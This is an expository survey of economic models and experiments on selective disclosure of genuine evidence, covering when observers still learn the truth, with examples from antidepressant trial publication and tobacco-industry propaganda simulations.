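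An expert who can design his own tests has more options. Lou (2023), in *Private Experimentation, Data Truncation, and Verifiable Disclosure*, gives the example of a professor who wants a raise from a dean. The dean initially thinks there is a 20% chance that the professor's research is good. She will give him a small raise if her estimate reaches 40% and a large one if it reaches 80%. The small raise is worth 1 to him and the large one 1.2. If she could see every test he ran, he would choose one that always gives a favourable result when the research is good and does so three eighths of the time when it is bad. The result would be favourable half the time, which would bring her estimate to exactly 40% and earn him the small raise.

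In private this plan fails. After a favourable result, he would be tempted to run a second, conclusive test and mention it only if it proved the research good. A dean who expects this will treat a favourable first result with nothing after it as a sign that the research is bad. His best option is a stricter test, which gives bad research a favourable result only one time in sixteen. He then gets a favourable result 25% of the time, but that result raises her belief that the research is good to 80% and earns him the large raise, so he has no reason to test further. His average payoff falls from 0.5 to 0.3, and she gets better information. Lou assumes that anyone who shows a result must also show all the earlier ones, so the professor can't hide early unfavourable results. Felgenhauer and Loerke (2017), in *Bayesian persuasion with private experimentation*, let the expert reveal any results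 he likes and similarly find that private testing persuades less often than public testing but gives the observer better information.

Drug companies often register some trials publicly in advance and may later run others in private. *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure* models an expert who runs one public experiment and can then run more in secret. If the observer knows that the expert can run at most five more, he can prove that he is hiding nothing by running five uninformative experiments and showing her all of them.

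If she doesn't know his limit, he can't do this. Suppose her response is worth 0 to him when her belief is below one third, 2 when it is between one and two thirds, and 3 above that. If the public experiment leaves her at one half, he can secretly run a conclusive test and report it only if the news is good. She therefore has reason to lower her belief when he reports nothing more. When many limits are plausible, this suspicion can leave him worse off in every equilibrium than if he could promise to stop testing. The problem disappears if the public experiment always leaves her at a belief where further good news couldn't help him, and it is small if she is nearly sure of his limit. If there is no upper bound on the number of secret tests, in one equilibrium he reveals the whole truth in the public experiment, because she would always suspect him of hiding the worst possible result.

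### Whether people distrust silence enough

These results assume that the observer is as suspicious as she should be. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested this assumption in the laboratory. A sender saw a whole number from 1 to 5, each equally likely, and could show it to a receiver or stay silent, but could not lie. The receiver then guessed the number. The receiver earned more for a more accurate guess, and the sender earned more for a higher one.

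Unravelling predicts that receivers will guess 1 when they are shown nothing, and that senders will show every higher number. Senders did show high numbers but often withheld low ones. Receivers who saw nothing guessed too high on average, so senders gained by withholding. Senders who withheld more also expected higher guesses, and their expectations were accurate on average, so they seem to have understood receivers better than the other way round. Receivers overestimated less when they learned the true number after every round.

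Perfect scepticism would also have been a mistake against these senders, because the right amount of distrust depends on what senders do. If they withheld only 1s and 2s, the hidden numbers would average 1.5, so a receiver who always guessed 1 would be too low on average.

In newer experiments, Farina and colleagues (2026) varied how much evidence senders held and how many results they could show. *Strategic Disclosure and the Design of Attention* interprets their findings, and those of Jin, Luca and Martin, as evidence that people correct for selection, but too little. Chen and Jin (2026), in *When Public Signals Backfire*, gave receivers a public signal that was correlated with the hidden fact. When the signal was favourable, senders disclosed less and receivers guessed higher after silence. The public signal could therefore leave receivers knowing less than they would have without it.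 The loss was greatest at intermediate correlations, where the signal was good enough to change how people read silence but too noisy to replace what senders withheld.

Feedback is much easier to give in a laboratory than in medicine. A doctor who never hears of a trial won't learn its result later, so she has little chance to discover that she has been too trusting.

### Antidepressant trials in the regulator's files and in journals

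Researchers can sometimes compare all the results an expert had with the ones he disclosed. Drug companies that want approval in the United States must register their trials with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and submit the results, whether or not they publish them. *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (Turner and colleagues, 2008) compared the FDA's reviews of 74 trials with the journal articles about them. The trials covered 12 drugs and 12,564 patients.

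| FDA's judgment | Trials | Published in agreement with the FDA | Published as positive despite the FDA's judgment | Not published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | – | 1 |
| Negative or questionable | 36 | 3 | 11 | 22 |

The FDA judged 51% of the trials positive, but 94% of the published ones appeared positive. Selective publication also inflated the drugs' apparent average benefit over placebo by about a third, from 0.31 standard deviations in the FDA's data to 0.41 in the journals. Each drug still beat placebo in the FDA's data.

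Besides the withheld trials, journals presented 11 published trials as positive despite the FDA's judgment. A reader who counted missing trials would not have caught these. The FDA could catch them because it had the original plans and knew which outcome each trial was meant to test. Even so, 37 of the 48 apparently positive articles (77%) described trials that the FDA also judged positive, so a careful reader should have given the 48 articles less weight without dismissing them.

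The comparison shows that publication fell far short of the full disclosure that unravelling predicts. The FDA knew which trials existed, but most readers couldn't tell an unpublished trial from one that nobody had run. The comparison can't show how far doctors were fooled, because it measured what companies and researchers published, not what readers believed. It also can't separate deliberate concealment from journals' lack of interest in negative results.

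Turner and colleagues repeated the comparison in 2022 with 30 trials of four newer antidepressants. The FDA judged half of them positive. Journals accurately reported 7 of the other 15, a much higher share than in the earlier set. The gap between the journals' estimate of the benefit and the FDA's was 0.05 standard deviations, half what it had been. Trial registration had become more common, which may explain some of the improvement, but the two sets covered different drugs and periods, so comparing them can't isolate the cause.

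A legal duty to report trial results has had limited success. *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure* cites a 2020 study by DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre, which found that about 41% of 4,209 trials due to report results did so within the one-year deadline. When most trials are late, a missing result is only weak evidence of bad news, and a company hiding bad results is hard to distinguish from one that is just slow to report.

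## Long-run learning from genuine but selected evidence

Some observers receive reports from an expert indefinitely. A credit rating agency, for example, gets a company's accounts every period. Bird and Frug show that when every report is genuine and the expert must always report something, whether selection merely delays learning or prevents it depends on how much choice the expert has over each report. If the expert has slightly too much, the observer may learn nothing from an endless run of genuine results.

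### Two results seen, one shown

In Bird and Frug's basic model, the expert runs a test twice in every period and must show the observer exactly one of the two results, unaltered. He therefore has a choice only when one result is a pass and the other a fail. The observer knows these rules and how accurate the test is, but she never sees the result he withholds.

Let θ be the probability that a single test passes. If the expert shows a failure whenever he has one, the observer sees a pass only when both tests pass, which has probability θ². If he shows a pass whenever he has one, she sees a failure only when both tests fail. By varying how often he shows the pass from a mixed pair, he can produce any rate in between:

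$$\theta^2 \le P(\text{pass shown}) \le 1-(1-\theta)^2$$

On the standard test, the expert can make the share of reported passes anywhere from 0.36 to 0.84 for a good product and from 0.16 to 0.64 for a bad one. These ranges overlap, so an expert who knows the quality can report passes half the time in both cases. Mixed pairs occur 48% of the time whatever the quality, and he chooses the fraction *x* of them from which to show the pass. He needs 0.36 + 0.48*x* = 0.5 if the product is good, which gives *x* = 29%, and 0.16 + 0.48*x* = 0.5 if it is bad, which gives *x* = 71%. Every report then has a likelihood ratio of 1, so no number of reports changes the observer's belief, even if she knows his strategy.

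A more accurate test removes this possibility. If a good product passes with probability 0.8 and a bad one with probability 0.2, the ranges are 0.64 to 0.96 and 0.04 to 0.36. Whatever the expert does, the long-run share of passes the observer sees will be at least 64% if the product is good and at most 36% if it is bad, so she can eventually tell which it is by counting passes. For a test that is equally accurate on good and bad products, the ranges stop overlapping once accuracy exceeds 1/√2, or about 0.707.

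Overlap allows the expert to block learning, but he might not do so. Suppose he shows a pass whenever he has one, whatever the quality. The observer then sees passes 84% of the time if the product is good and 64% if it is bad, and she learns the truth. She learns faster than she would from one honest result per period. Her log-odds move towards the truth by an average of 0.099 per report if the product is good and 0.118 if it is bad, compared with 0.081 for an honest result. A reported failure now means that both tests failed, which is stronger evidence than a single failure. If she saw both results every time, the average would rise to 0.162.

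Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2021), in *Strategic Sample Selection*, work out more generally when the best of several results is more informative than one chosen at random, for an observer who knows how many there were. Selection pushes results upwards, which she can correct for, but it also changes how tightly they cluster. When measurement errors follow a bell curve, the highest results cluster more tightly, so the best result is more informative. When errors follow an exponential distribution, which produces more extreme high values, the best result is less informative.

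Selection by a fixed and known rule can therefore help the observer. The expert who keeps her ignorant on the standard test instead varies his rule with the true state, showing the pass from 29% of mixed pairs in one state and from 71% in the other.

### A law of large numbers that selection cannot break

Bird and Frug's general result covers any number of states and many kinds of reporting rule. In each period the expert sees a sample, and the rules specify which reports he may send for each possible sample. Each state of the world therefore has a set of report distributions that he could produce in a single period. In the two-draw model, this set is the range of pass rates.

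By their *manipulation-proof law of large numbers*, the observer's belief converges to the truth whatever the expert does, if no two states have a distribution in common. This holds even if the expert knows the state and adapts to everything that has happened so far.

The proof is easiest to follow with the 0.8 test and a good product:

1. In each period, whatever the expert has seen or planned, the probability that he shows a pass lies between 0.64 and 0.96.
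2. The average of these probabilities over all periods must lie in the same range.
3. By a version of the law of large numbers that allows each period to depend on earlier ones, the actual share of passes gets ever closer to this average.
4. The share of passes therefore ends up in or very near the range for a good product, and a gap separates this from the range for a bad one.

The same argument works with more than two possible reports, because the set of distributions the expert can produce always contains every mixture of its members. Brandão, Harrow and colleagues (2013), in *Adversarial hypothesis testing and a quantum Stein's Lemma for restricted measurements*, illustrate why mixtures matter. Suppose an observer wants to tell whether flips come from a fair coin or from an opponent with two biased coins, one landing heads a third of the time and the other two thirds. If the opponent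 picks one of the biased coins at random before each flip, the results look exactly like those of a fair coin. An observer who compared the fair coin only with each biased coin separately would wrongly conclude that she could tell the difference.

The theorem also covers an expert who runs one test per period and, with probability *f*, can replace the result with anything he likes. His pass rate can then be anywhere from (1 − *f*)θ to (1 − *f*)θ + *f*. On the standard test, the ranges for good and bad products first meet when 0.6(1 − *f*) = 0.4(1 − *f*) + *f*, which gives *f* = 1/6. The observer therefore still learns the truth if the expert can fake fewer than one report in six. The limit rises to three in eight on the 0.8 test, but no test is accurate enough if he can fake every report.

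### When the ranges overlap

Bird and Frug prove that if the ranges overlap in more than a single point, an informed expert can produce any finite set of long-run beliefs in the observer, with any probabilities, provided that the beliefs average to her prior. The beliefs of any observer who understands the expert satisfy that condition anyway, so in this case requiring him to show genuine results does not further limit what he can make her believe in the long run.

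Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011), in *Bayesian Persuasion*, work out how much an expert can gain when this condition is the only limit. In their example, 30% of defendants are guilty, and a judge convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor designs an investigation that always points to guilt if the defendant is guilty and does so three sevenths of the time if he is innocent. It therefore points to guilt in 60% of cases. In those cases the judge puts the probability of guilt at exactly 50%, so she convicts 60% of defendants while knowing that only 30% are guilty. The prosecutor must be able to choose any investigation and must commit to reporting whatever it finds.

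Bird and Frug's expert can neither choose his test nor commit to a plan. Suppose the observer starts with a 30% belief that the product is good and accepts it when her belief is at least 60%. If she learned the truth, she would accept 30% of the time. The expert does best when her belief ends at either 60% or zero. Her final belief must average 30%, so each occurs half the time and the Kamenica–Gentzkow bound on acceptance is 50%.

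The expert can reach this bound on the standard test by using the long-run share of passes as a code. He picks two shares inside the overlap, such as 55% and 45%. If the product is good, he always aims for 55%. If it is bad, he aims for 55% with probability 2/7 and for 45% otherwise, and then keeps to his choice for ever. An observer who eventually sees 55% passes should believe that the product is good with probability

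$$\frac{0.3}{0.3 + 0.7 \times 2/7} = 0.6$$

She therefore accepts. If she sees 45%, she knows the product is bad. She sees 55% half the time, so she accepts half the time. The code would work as well if 45% were the favourable share, since either share is possible for either product.

With three levels of quality, the expert may be able to hide some differences but not others. Suppose low, medium and high quality products pass with probability 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. The ranges are then 0.04 to 0.36, 0.25 to 0.75, and 0.64 to 0.96. The expert can't make a low quality product look like a high quality one, but he can make a medium one look like either, and he can toss a coin at the start to decide which. If the observer begins with 60% on medium and 20% on each extreme, she will eventually rule out one extreme but still give medium a probability of 0.3/(0.3 + 0.2) = 60%. She will therefore never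 act if she first needs to be confident that the quality is low or high.

### Whether the expert would follow such a plan

The code shows what an expert could do, but an expert who wants the observer to accept would not willingly send the 45% signal. Bird and Frug therefore also look for plans that he would choose to follow. In this version, the expert knows the quality and wants the observer to accept as often and as early as possible. She decides again in every period whether to accept.

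In one such plan, the expert shows a pass whenever he has one until the observer's belief reaches 60%, and then switches to uninformative reports. He has no reason to depart from this plan, because a pass helps him before acceptance and no report can hurt him afterwards. On the standard test, each pass in the first phase multiplies the odds by 0.84/0.64 = 1.31, and each failure multiplies them by 0.16/0.36 = 0.44. Five passes in a row take the observer from 30% to 63%. She eventually accepts every good product, but also some bad ones.

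This plan falls slightly short of the bound because her belief can jump past 60%, to as much as 66%. Her beliefs must average 30%, so the higher they are when she accepts, the less often she can accept. She accepts between 45% and 50% of the time, which is much closer to the bound than to the 30% acceptance rate if she learned the truth.

To get closer still, the expert must bring her belief to exactly 60%. After three passes in a row it is 49%, and two more ordinary passes would overshoot to 63%. So for one period, an expert with a good product shows the pass from only 82% of mixed pairs. This weakens a pass just enough to take her belief to 53.3%, and an ordinary pass then takes it to exactly 60%.

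An expert who wants acceptance needs a reason to show a failure when he has a pass. In the equilibrium, a pass in that special period leads to a waiting phase in which reports are uninformative and the observer does not accept. The wait is just long enough to make an expert with a good product indifferent between showing the pass and showing the failure. He can bring the acceptance rate as close to 50% as he likes by repeating this whenever the observer's belief falls back.

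The method works if her initial belief is at most 53.3%, the level at which one ordinary pass would lead her to accept. Bird and Frug prove that no equilibrium gets arbitrarily close to the bound if her belief starts between 53.3% and 60%, although the simple plan still works.

Reaching the exact bound takes a lot of coordination, since the observer and the expert must agree on when reports count and how long each wait lasts. The simple plan needs much less. Both plans require an expert with a good product to stop trying to prove it once the observer accepts him. He is indifferent between stopping and continuing, because she no longer learns from his reports. In another equilibrium, he shows every pass he can, forever, and she learns the truth. Bird and Frug's result therefore gives the highest acceptance rate an expert can sustain, and he may achieve less.

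### An expert who starts out ignorant

An expert may have to start reporting before he knows the truth himself. In Bird and Frug's example, a bureaucrat reports to a newly elected politician who wants to know which of two reforms is right and will enact one as soon as she is confident enough. The bureaucrat would have to implement the reform, so he wants her never to become that confident. Each period he sees two results and must show her one of them.

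At first he can't avoid informing her. When his pair is mixed, he can't tell which state is true, so he must show the pass equally often in both states. Two passes are more common in one state and two failures in the other, and he can't offset this.

But he can learn faster than she does. Suppose he starts by showing one of the two results at random. She learns as much as she would from one honest result per period, and he also learns from the result he hides. On the standard test, seven periods are enough. The majority of his seven hidden results then points to the truth 71% of the time.

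From then on he can use mixed pairs to contradict what he privately believes. If his hidden results suggest that the product is good, he shows the failure. If they suggest that it is bad, he shows the pass. The chances that the observer sees a pass become

$$P(\text{pass shown} \mid \text{good}) = 0.36 + 0.48 \times 0.29 = 0.499$$

$$P(\text{pass shown} \mid \text{bad}) = 0.16 + 0.48 \times 0.71 = 0.501$$

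Passes are now very slightly more common for a bad product. Choosing at random makes them more common for a good product, so some mixture of the two rules makes them equally common for both. The observer then stops learning. With only five hidden results, passes would still be more common for a good product, by 51% to 49%, even if he contradicted himself every time.

The politician learns something during the first seven periods. If she starts at even odds, her belief ends between 5.5% and 94.5%, and it favours the right answer 71% of the time. But her belief doesn't change after that, so if she needs 95% confidence to act, she will never enact a reform. According to Bird and Frug, a more complicated opening strategy would protect the bureaucrat even if the politician needed only 92.5% confidence.

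The more accurate the test, the more the expert must know before he can block learning. At an accuracy of 0.7, the same calculation gives 23 periods instead of seven. At 0.707 or above, he can never know enough to block it. The number of periods doesn't depend on the observer's prior. If she has private evidence, she can still learn from it, but it doesn't make his reports informative.

### Cleaning the data before averaging

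When a report can take more than two values, matching the average report in both states isn't enough to hide the truth. In Bird and Frug's example, an expert draws three numbers per period, each −2, 0 or 2. He must discard one as "unrepresentative" and report the average of the other two. In the positive state, the probabilities of −2, 0 and 2 are 1/3 − ζ, 1/3 and 1/3 + ζ. In the negative state, the probabilities of −2 and 2 are swapped.

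To hide the state, the expert might discard the highest number when the state is positive and the lowest when it is negative. If ζ is about 0.141, the average report is then zero in both states. The variance is the same too, but the reports are not equally common:

| Report | Positive state | Negative state |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 9.6% | 10.7% |
| −1 | 24.6% | 22.5% |
| 0 | 32.5% | 32.5% |
| 1 | 22.5% | 24.6% |
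| 2 | 10.7% | 9.6% |

An observer will eventually learn the state if she counts each kind of report, but never if she tracks only the running average. Even with counting, the frequencies differ so little between states that she would need roughly 1,000 reports to go from even odds to 95% confidence.

If the evidence is weaker, the expert can hide the state completely. When ζ is 1/9, he can make his reports follow the same distribution in both states, with −2 and 2 each appearing 8.8% of the time, −1 and 1 each appearing 23%, and 0 appearing 36.4%. To do this in the positive state, he usually discards the highest number but sometimes discards the lowest, with a probability that depends on the sample. For example, if the sample is −2, 0, 2, he discards the 2 five times out of six and the −2 otherwise. Checking a summary statistic is therefore a weaker safeguard than checking the full distribution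 of reports, and even someone who checks the full distribution may learn nothing about the state.

### More tests behind each report

Bird and Frug analyse two tests per report. Their theorem also applies when the expert runs more than two tests and shows only one result. The following calculation is not in their paper.

Suppose he runs *n* tests per period. He is forced to show a pass only if all *n* tests pass, and forced to show a failure only if all *n* fail. His pass rate can therefore lie anywhere from θⁿ to 1 − (1 − θ)ⁿ. If the test has accuracy φ for both good and bad products, the lowest pass rate for a good product is φⁿ and the highest for a bad one is 1 − φⁿ. The ranges meet or overlap when

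$$\varphi^n \le \tfrac{1}{2}$$

The chance that all *n* results are correct is φⁿ, so an informed expert can block learning once at least half of his batches contain a misleading result.

| Accuracy of each test | Tests per report needed to block learning |
|---|---|
| 0.6 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 4 |
| 0.9 | 7 |
| 0.95 | 14 |
| 0.99 | 69 |

For accurate tests, the number the expert needs to run is about 0.69 divided by the error rate, so cutting the error rate to a tenth means the expert must run about ten times as many. This may not be much protection if tests take little time and money, as they often do when a computer runs them.

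The outcome is different when the test never errs in one direction. If a good product always passes, for example, any failure an expert shows proves that the product is bad. Whatever the batch size, an expert with a bad product will eventually get a batch with no passes and have to show a failure, though larger batches delay this.

Requiring the expert to show more of each batch helps, but perhaps less than one would expect. Suppose he runs 1,000 standard tests per report and may leave out 300. A good product yields about 600 passes and 400 failures, and a bad one the reverse. He can nearly always show 350 of each whether the product is good or bad, and he can balance the rare exceptions between the two cases. He leaves out 30% of his data, less than the third that Gao's expert had to drop, because here he also hides passes when the product is good.

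The observer can sometimes do better by restricting the expert's choice than by asking for more reports. If each test has an accuracy of 0.8 and she could limit him to three tests per report, she would be certain to learn the truth eventually, whereas with four she might never learn it. Fishman and Hagerty (1990), in *The Optimal Amount of Discretion to Allow in Disclosure*, reached a related conclusion for a single disclosure. They found that rules limiting which information an expert may choose to disclose can sometimes make what he discloses more informative.

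### How long the observer may have to wait

Bird and Frug prove that the observer will learn the truth when the ranges are separate, but they don't address how fast. Brandão and colleagues answer much of that question. They study an opponent who sees all earlier results and then chooses the distribution of the next one from a fixed set, with a different set for each state. If each set contains all mixtures of its members and the two sets don't overlap, the chance of a wrong conclusion still falls exponentially with the number of results. The rate depends on how close the two sets' nearest distributions are to each other. The observer can achieve this rate with a simple test if she knows the sets, even if she doesn't know the opponent's strategy.

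In *Sequential Adversarial Hypothesis Testing* (Modak, Bakshi and colleagues, 2025), the observer can stop as soon as she is confident. In the worst case, the expected number of reports is roughly the log-odds she wants divided by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the closest pair of distributions.

With a test accuracy of 0.8 and two draws per report, the closest pass rates are 0.64 and 0.36, which have a divergence of 0.161. The observer needs about 18 reports to go from even odds to 95%, compared with about four honest results. At an accuracy of 0.71, just above the point where learning becomes certain, the closest rates are 0.504 and 0.496, and she needs about 22,000 reports, compared with eight honest results. An observer with a limited lifetime or budget is hardly better off at 0.71 than at 0.70, where an expert can stop her from learning altogether.

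These figures assume that the expert, like the bureaucrat, wants to obstruct the observer. Bird and Frug's reputation model has an expert who wants to look good instead. They find that when the ranges are separate, he shows a pass whenever he can in the only equilibrium. On the 0.8 test with two draws, the observer then learns about as fast as she would from honest results if the product is good, and faster if it is bad.

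Even an expert who always shows his best result can make learning very slow if he has enough results to choose from. Suppose he runs the standard test 20 times per report and shows a pass whenever he has one. An expert with a bad product has to show a failure only once in about 27,000 reports, and one with a good product almost never does. The observer learns mostly from the absence of failures, so she would need about 80,000 reports to become 95% confident that a good product is good.

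### What the observer has to know

The theorem assumes that the observer knows how accurate the test is and what the expert is allowed to do with the results. If she thinks he runs two tests per report when he really runs four, she may mistake a pass rate he achieved by selecting which results to report for proof of quality. She also knows how many reports to expect, because exactly one arrives each period.

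*Selective Disclosure in Overlapping Generations* (Antić and Pei, 2026) shows what can happen when a learner doesn't know how many results there were. In its model, each person in an endless chain sees one genuine result, then chooses which of the results they have to pass on, wanting the next person to be as optimistic as possible. Parents who tell their children stories about hard work paying off are one example. Messages sometimes fail to arrive, and then the next person starts with nothing. Nobody knows when this last happened, or therefore how many results the earlier members of the chain have seen.

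Antić and Pei find that more reliable messages make people more selective about the results they pass on. As the chance that a message fails approaches zero, people pass on only the most favourable kind of result, at least in equilibria that satisfy one of two plausible conditions. The opposite happens in Dye's model, where the expert has at most one result and showing it proves that he is hiding nothing. In Antić and Pei's chain, each result shown suggests another stretch of time in which people may have seen and hidden bad ones. These stretches are likely to be longer when messages are more reliable, so a result must be very favourable to be worth passing on.

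In the standard test, such a record may be very weak evidence. Suppose everyone forwards every pass and no failures, and each message arrives with probability 0.99. An extra pass then multiplies the odds that the product is good by only 1.008, instead of the 1.5 it would if failures were forwarded too. Someone who starts at even odds and inherits 60 passes should be just 52% confident that the product is good, because a long chain of people testing a bad product could easily have produced as many. If they knew that the 60 passes came from 100 tests, they would be almost certain that the product was good.

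## Observers who do not know how the evidence was selected

The person who inherits those 60 passes at least knows that other people dropped the failures. Many observers know less. Some don't realise that anyone selected the results. Others know that someone did but are unsure what rule they used, or doubt that the reports depend on the truth at all.

### Becoming certain of something false

Suppose an expert with a bad product runs the standard test twice per report and shows a pass whenever he has one, so that 64% of his reports are passes. A naive observer reads them as a random sample, so her log-odds that the product is good rise by an average of

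$$(0.64 - 0.36) \times \ln 1.5 \approx 0.114$$

per report. Honest results on a product that really is good would raise them by only 0.081. She therefore becomes certain that the bad product is good, and she typically reaches 95% after about 26 reports, compared with 36 honest ones.

If 64 of the first 100 reports are passes, an observer who does not know the expert's selection rule will put the odds at 1.5²⁸, or about 85,000 to 1, in favour of the product. An observer who knew the rule would put the odds at about 130,000 to 1 against it from the same reports.

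The 64% pass rate in the record could warn the naive observer that her model is wrong, since she expects either 60% or 40% in the long run. Over 100 reports the difference could easily be luck, but over 10,000 it could not. She ignores it even then. Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz (2016) explain in *Fragility of asymptotic agreement under Bayesian learning* that an observer who is certain of her model attributes any mismatch to chance, however large the sample. She uses Bayes' rule to compare only the explanations she allows for, and because 64% is closer to 60% than to 40%, she favours 60%.

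The general result goes back to Berk (1966). If the true process is not among the explanations an observer considers, her belief concentrates on whichever of them is closest to it in Kullback–Leibler divergence. Here the divergence is 0.003 for a good product and 0.117 for a bad one. If two explanations are equally close, her belief may never settle. This would happen to a naive observer if the expert arranged to show passes exactly half the time. An observer who understood his selection would stay at her prior, but the naive one would swing forever between near-certainty that the product is good and near-certainty that it is bad.

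A more accurate test gives the naive observer some protection. If the expert shows the best of *n* results from a test with accuracy φ, she goes wrong when he can show a pass for a bad product more than half the time, which means φⁿ < ½. An informed expert can stop a fully rational observer from learning under almost exactly the same condition. Fooling the naive observer is much easier, though, because the expert only has to show his best result each time and doesn't need to know the truth.

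Partial scepticism may not be enough. Suppose she thinks the expert picks the better result half the time and otherwise shows one at random. She then expects a good product to pass 72% of the time and a bad one 52%. The actual rate of 64% is closer to the figure for a good product, so she still becomes certain that the product is good, although reaching 95% confidence now takes about 200 reports. She reaches the right answer only if she believes he selects at least 57% of the time.

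Small errors about the rule are therefore harmless in this example, but they aren't always. *Learning About Informativeness* (Huang, 2024) contrasts work by Bohren and Hauser, in which people still learn despite minor errors in their models, with work by Frick, Iijima and Ishii, in which slightly misjudging other people's preferences can make learning fail.

### How often people forget what they cannot see

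Enke (2020), in *What You See Is All There Is*, measured this kind of naivety in a laboratory at the University of Bonn. A computer drew six numbers, each equally likely to be 50, 70, 90, 110, 130 or 150, and Enke paid participants to estimate their average accurately. Each participant saw one number and guessed whether the average was above or below 100. The computer then showed all the remaining numbers on that side of 100, adding numbers from the other side only if it had fewer than three to show. Participants had to answer questions about this rule correctly before starting. Someone who guessed "above" could therefore work out that every hidden number was 50, 70 or 90, and count each one as 70, the average of the three.

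In one task, participants who guessed "above" saw 150, 110, 150 and 110. The correct estimate, which counts each of the two hidden numbers as 70, was 110, and the fully naive estimate, which averages only the visible numbers, was 130. The median answer was 120. A control group saw a 70 in place of each hidden number, and its median answer was 110. Across eight tasks, the answers of the 74 people who saw selected numbers were shifted 40% to 60% of the way from the correct estimate to the fully naive one, compared with those of the 38 people in the control group.

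Few participants corrected halfway. Across three versions of the experiment, Enke classifies 60% of participants as either fully correct or fully naive. Among those who answered consistently enough to have a clear type, the figure was 87%. If readers of a long run of selected reports divide in the same way, some will learn the truth and others will become certain of the opposite, so an average error of one half would describe neither group well.

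The naive participants mostly seem to have forgotten the hidden numbers rather than struggled to correct for them. When Enke asked directly for the average of numbers known to be above or below 100, almost 80% of people got it right. In another version, the computer hid numbers at random, so there was no selection to correct for, and many participants still averaged only the numbers they could see. Harder arithmetic made people more likely to forget. A one-line hint to pay attention to the numbers not shown reduced the error by about half.

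Participants in Enke's experiment who learned the true answer after each round were as naive as the rest, although feedback did make people more sceptical in Jin, Luca and Martin's experiments on silence. Enke's participants also knew exactly how the computer chose what to show them, an advantage that few readers of real reports have.

Barron, Huck and Jehiel (2024), in *Everyday Econometricians*, also found that people strongly neglected selection in a game where they decided whether to invest after seeing how other people's investments had turned out. The error was worse when the other investors were more sophisticated. This makes sense if skilled investors avoid more bad projects, because the visible results then look better than those of a typical project.

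### A propagandist who shares only genuine studies

In 1954 a research committee set up by the American tobacco industry sent a pamphlet to nearly 200,000 doctors, journalists and policy makers. It emphasized studies that favoured the industry, including independent ones. Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner (2018), in *How to Beat Science and Influence People*, use computer simulations to study how much damage such selective emphasis could do if every study were genuine.

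In a typical setting, 20 scientists compare two treatments. Everyone knows that treatment A works 50% of the time. Treatment B works 55% of the time, but the scientists know only that it is either slightly better or slightly worse than A. In each round, every scientist who favours B tries it ten times. The scientists share their results with their neighbours and update their beliefs by Bayes' rule. Policy makers do no research but listen to some of the scientists. At the start, their average belief that B is better is 25%. They also hear from a propagandist, who sends them every study in which B worked less than half the time.

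Weatherall and colleagues ran each setting 1,000 times and measured policy makers' beliefs once every scientist was more than 99% sure that B was better. Policy makers lagged only slightly behind the scientists unless the propagandist was present, in which case they often became nearly certain that A was better. The propagandist's effect was weaker when policy makers listened to more scientists.

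A calculation that is not in the paper shows why. Once all 20 scientists are testing B, about 26% of their studies will show fewer than five successes in ten trials, so the propagandist has about five studies to share per round. Each one lowers a policy maker's log-odds by 0.61 on average, while a study she gets directly from a scientist raises them by only 0.20 on average. She must hear from 16 of the 20 scientists before their combined influence outweighs the propagandist's.

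Part of the propagandist's advantage comes from repetition, because the observer counts a study twice if she gets it from both him and a scientist. If she ignored duplicates, nine scientists would be enough. Weatherall and colleagues also ran simulations without double counting and found the propagandist weaker but still effective.

Small studies help the propagandist most. B succeeds in fewer than half the trials in 26% of ten-trial studies, but in fewer than one in a thousand studies with 1,000 trials each. If a policy maker listens to a fixed number of scientists, increasing the total number of scientists often makes things worse, because they produce more misleading chance results for the propagandist to share. A long scientific debate also helps the propagandist if he is already winning.

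A propagandist can also run his own studies and publish only the ones he likes. This works best when each study is as small as possible. With enough money for 1,000 trials of B, he could run 1,000 one-trial studies and publish only the failures, about 450 of them, making it look as if B never works. A single study of 1,000 trials would almost certainly favour B, leaving him nothing to publish. Weatherall and colleagues conclude that sharing other people's studies is often more effective than running new ones, as well as cheaper and less risky, and that outright fraud is rarely worth the trouble.

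They also simulated a journalist who tries to be fair by reporting one study on each side in every round. Policy makers who relied on the journalist still moved towards the truth, but often much more slowly than if they had seen two studies picked at random.

Weatherall and colleagues describe their policy makers as rational, but these policy makers are naive in the sense used here, because they never ask why the propagandist sends them only unfavourable studies of B. Suppose a policy maker knew the propagandist's rule and knew that all 20 scientists were testing B. She would expect about five unfavourable studies per round if B were better and about ten if it were worse. Receiving only five would be evidence for B, so the propagandist would be helping her learn the truth. Weatherall and colleagues accept that policy makers might adjust for filtered evidence, but warn that some reasonable-looking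 ways of discounting unreliable sources can leave people permanently polarized.

Later modellers have changed the assumptions. In a model that Olsson introduced in 2011, people use Bayes' rule to revise both their belief in a claim and their trust in each source, according to *A Bayesian Agent-Based Framework for Argument Exchange Across Networks* (2023). In *Industry Influencing Collective Scientific Reasoning*, Schöppl describes limitations of the earlier propaganda models and offers an alternative based on exchanging arguments. It distinguishes industry influence that filters results from influence that steers scientists towards experiments unlikely to reveal much.

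Correcting for missing results would not help against the second kind, or against a historical tactic that Weatherall and colleagues describe. The tobacco industry supported Wilhelm Hueper, whose sound research linked asbestos to lung cancer, because evidence of other causes of the disease drew attention away from smoking.

The simulations show that selective sharing could have delayed action on smoking, but not how much of the actual delay it caused, since smoking was also deeply rooted in the culture and the industry gave a lot of money to politicians.

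### Two observers who never agree

An observer who knows that the expert selects his results, but not how, can give each possible rule a probability and learn about the rule and the product together. Acemoglu and colleagues work out where this leads. After an endless record she knows the long-run share of passes, ρ, exactly, and luck no longer matters. Her final odds are

$$\frac{P(\text{good} \mid \rho)}{P(\text{bad} \mid \rho)} = \frac{f_{\text{good}}(\rho)}{f_{\text{bad}}(\rho)} \times \frac{P(\text{good})}{P(\text{bad})}$$

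where *f* measures how probable she thought a share of ρ was, before she saw any reports, for a product of that quality. If she thought it possible for both, she never becomes certain.

In the two-draw model from the previous section, suppose two observers start at even odds that the product is good and agree about the accuracy of the standard test. Both see the same endless record, in which half the reports are passes. The expert must then have shown the pass from 29% of his mixed pairs if the product is good, or from 71% if it is bad. The first observer suspects that the expert wants to sell the product, and before seeing the record she thought a 71% rate was twice as likely as a 29% rate. She ends up believing there is a 1/3 chance that the product is good. The second suspects that the expert works for a competitor, and she thought the 29% rate was twice as likely. She ends up at 2/3.

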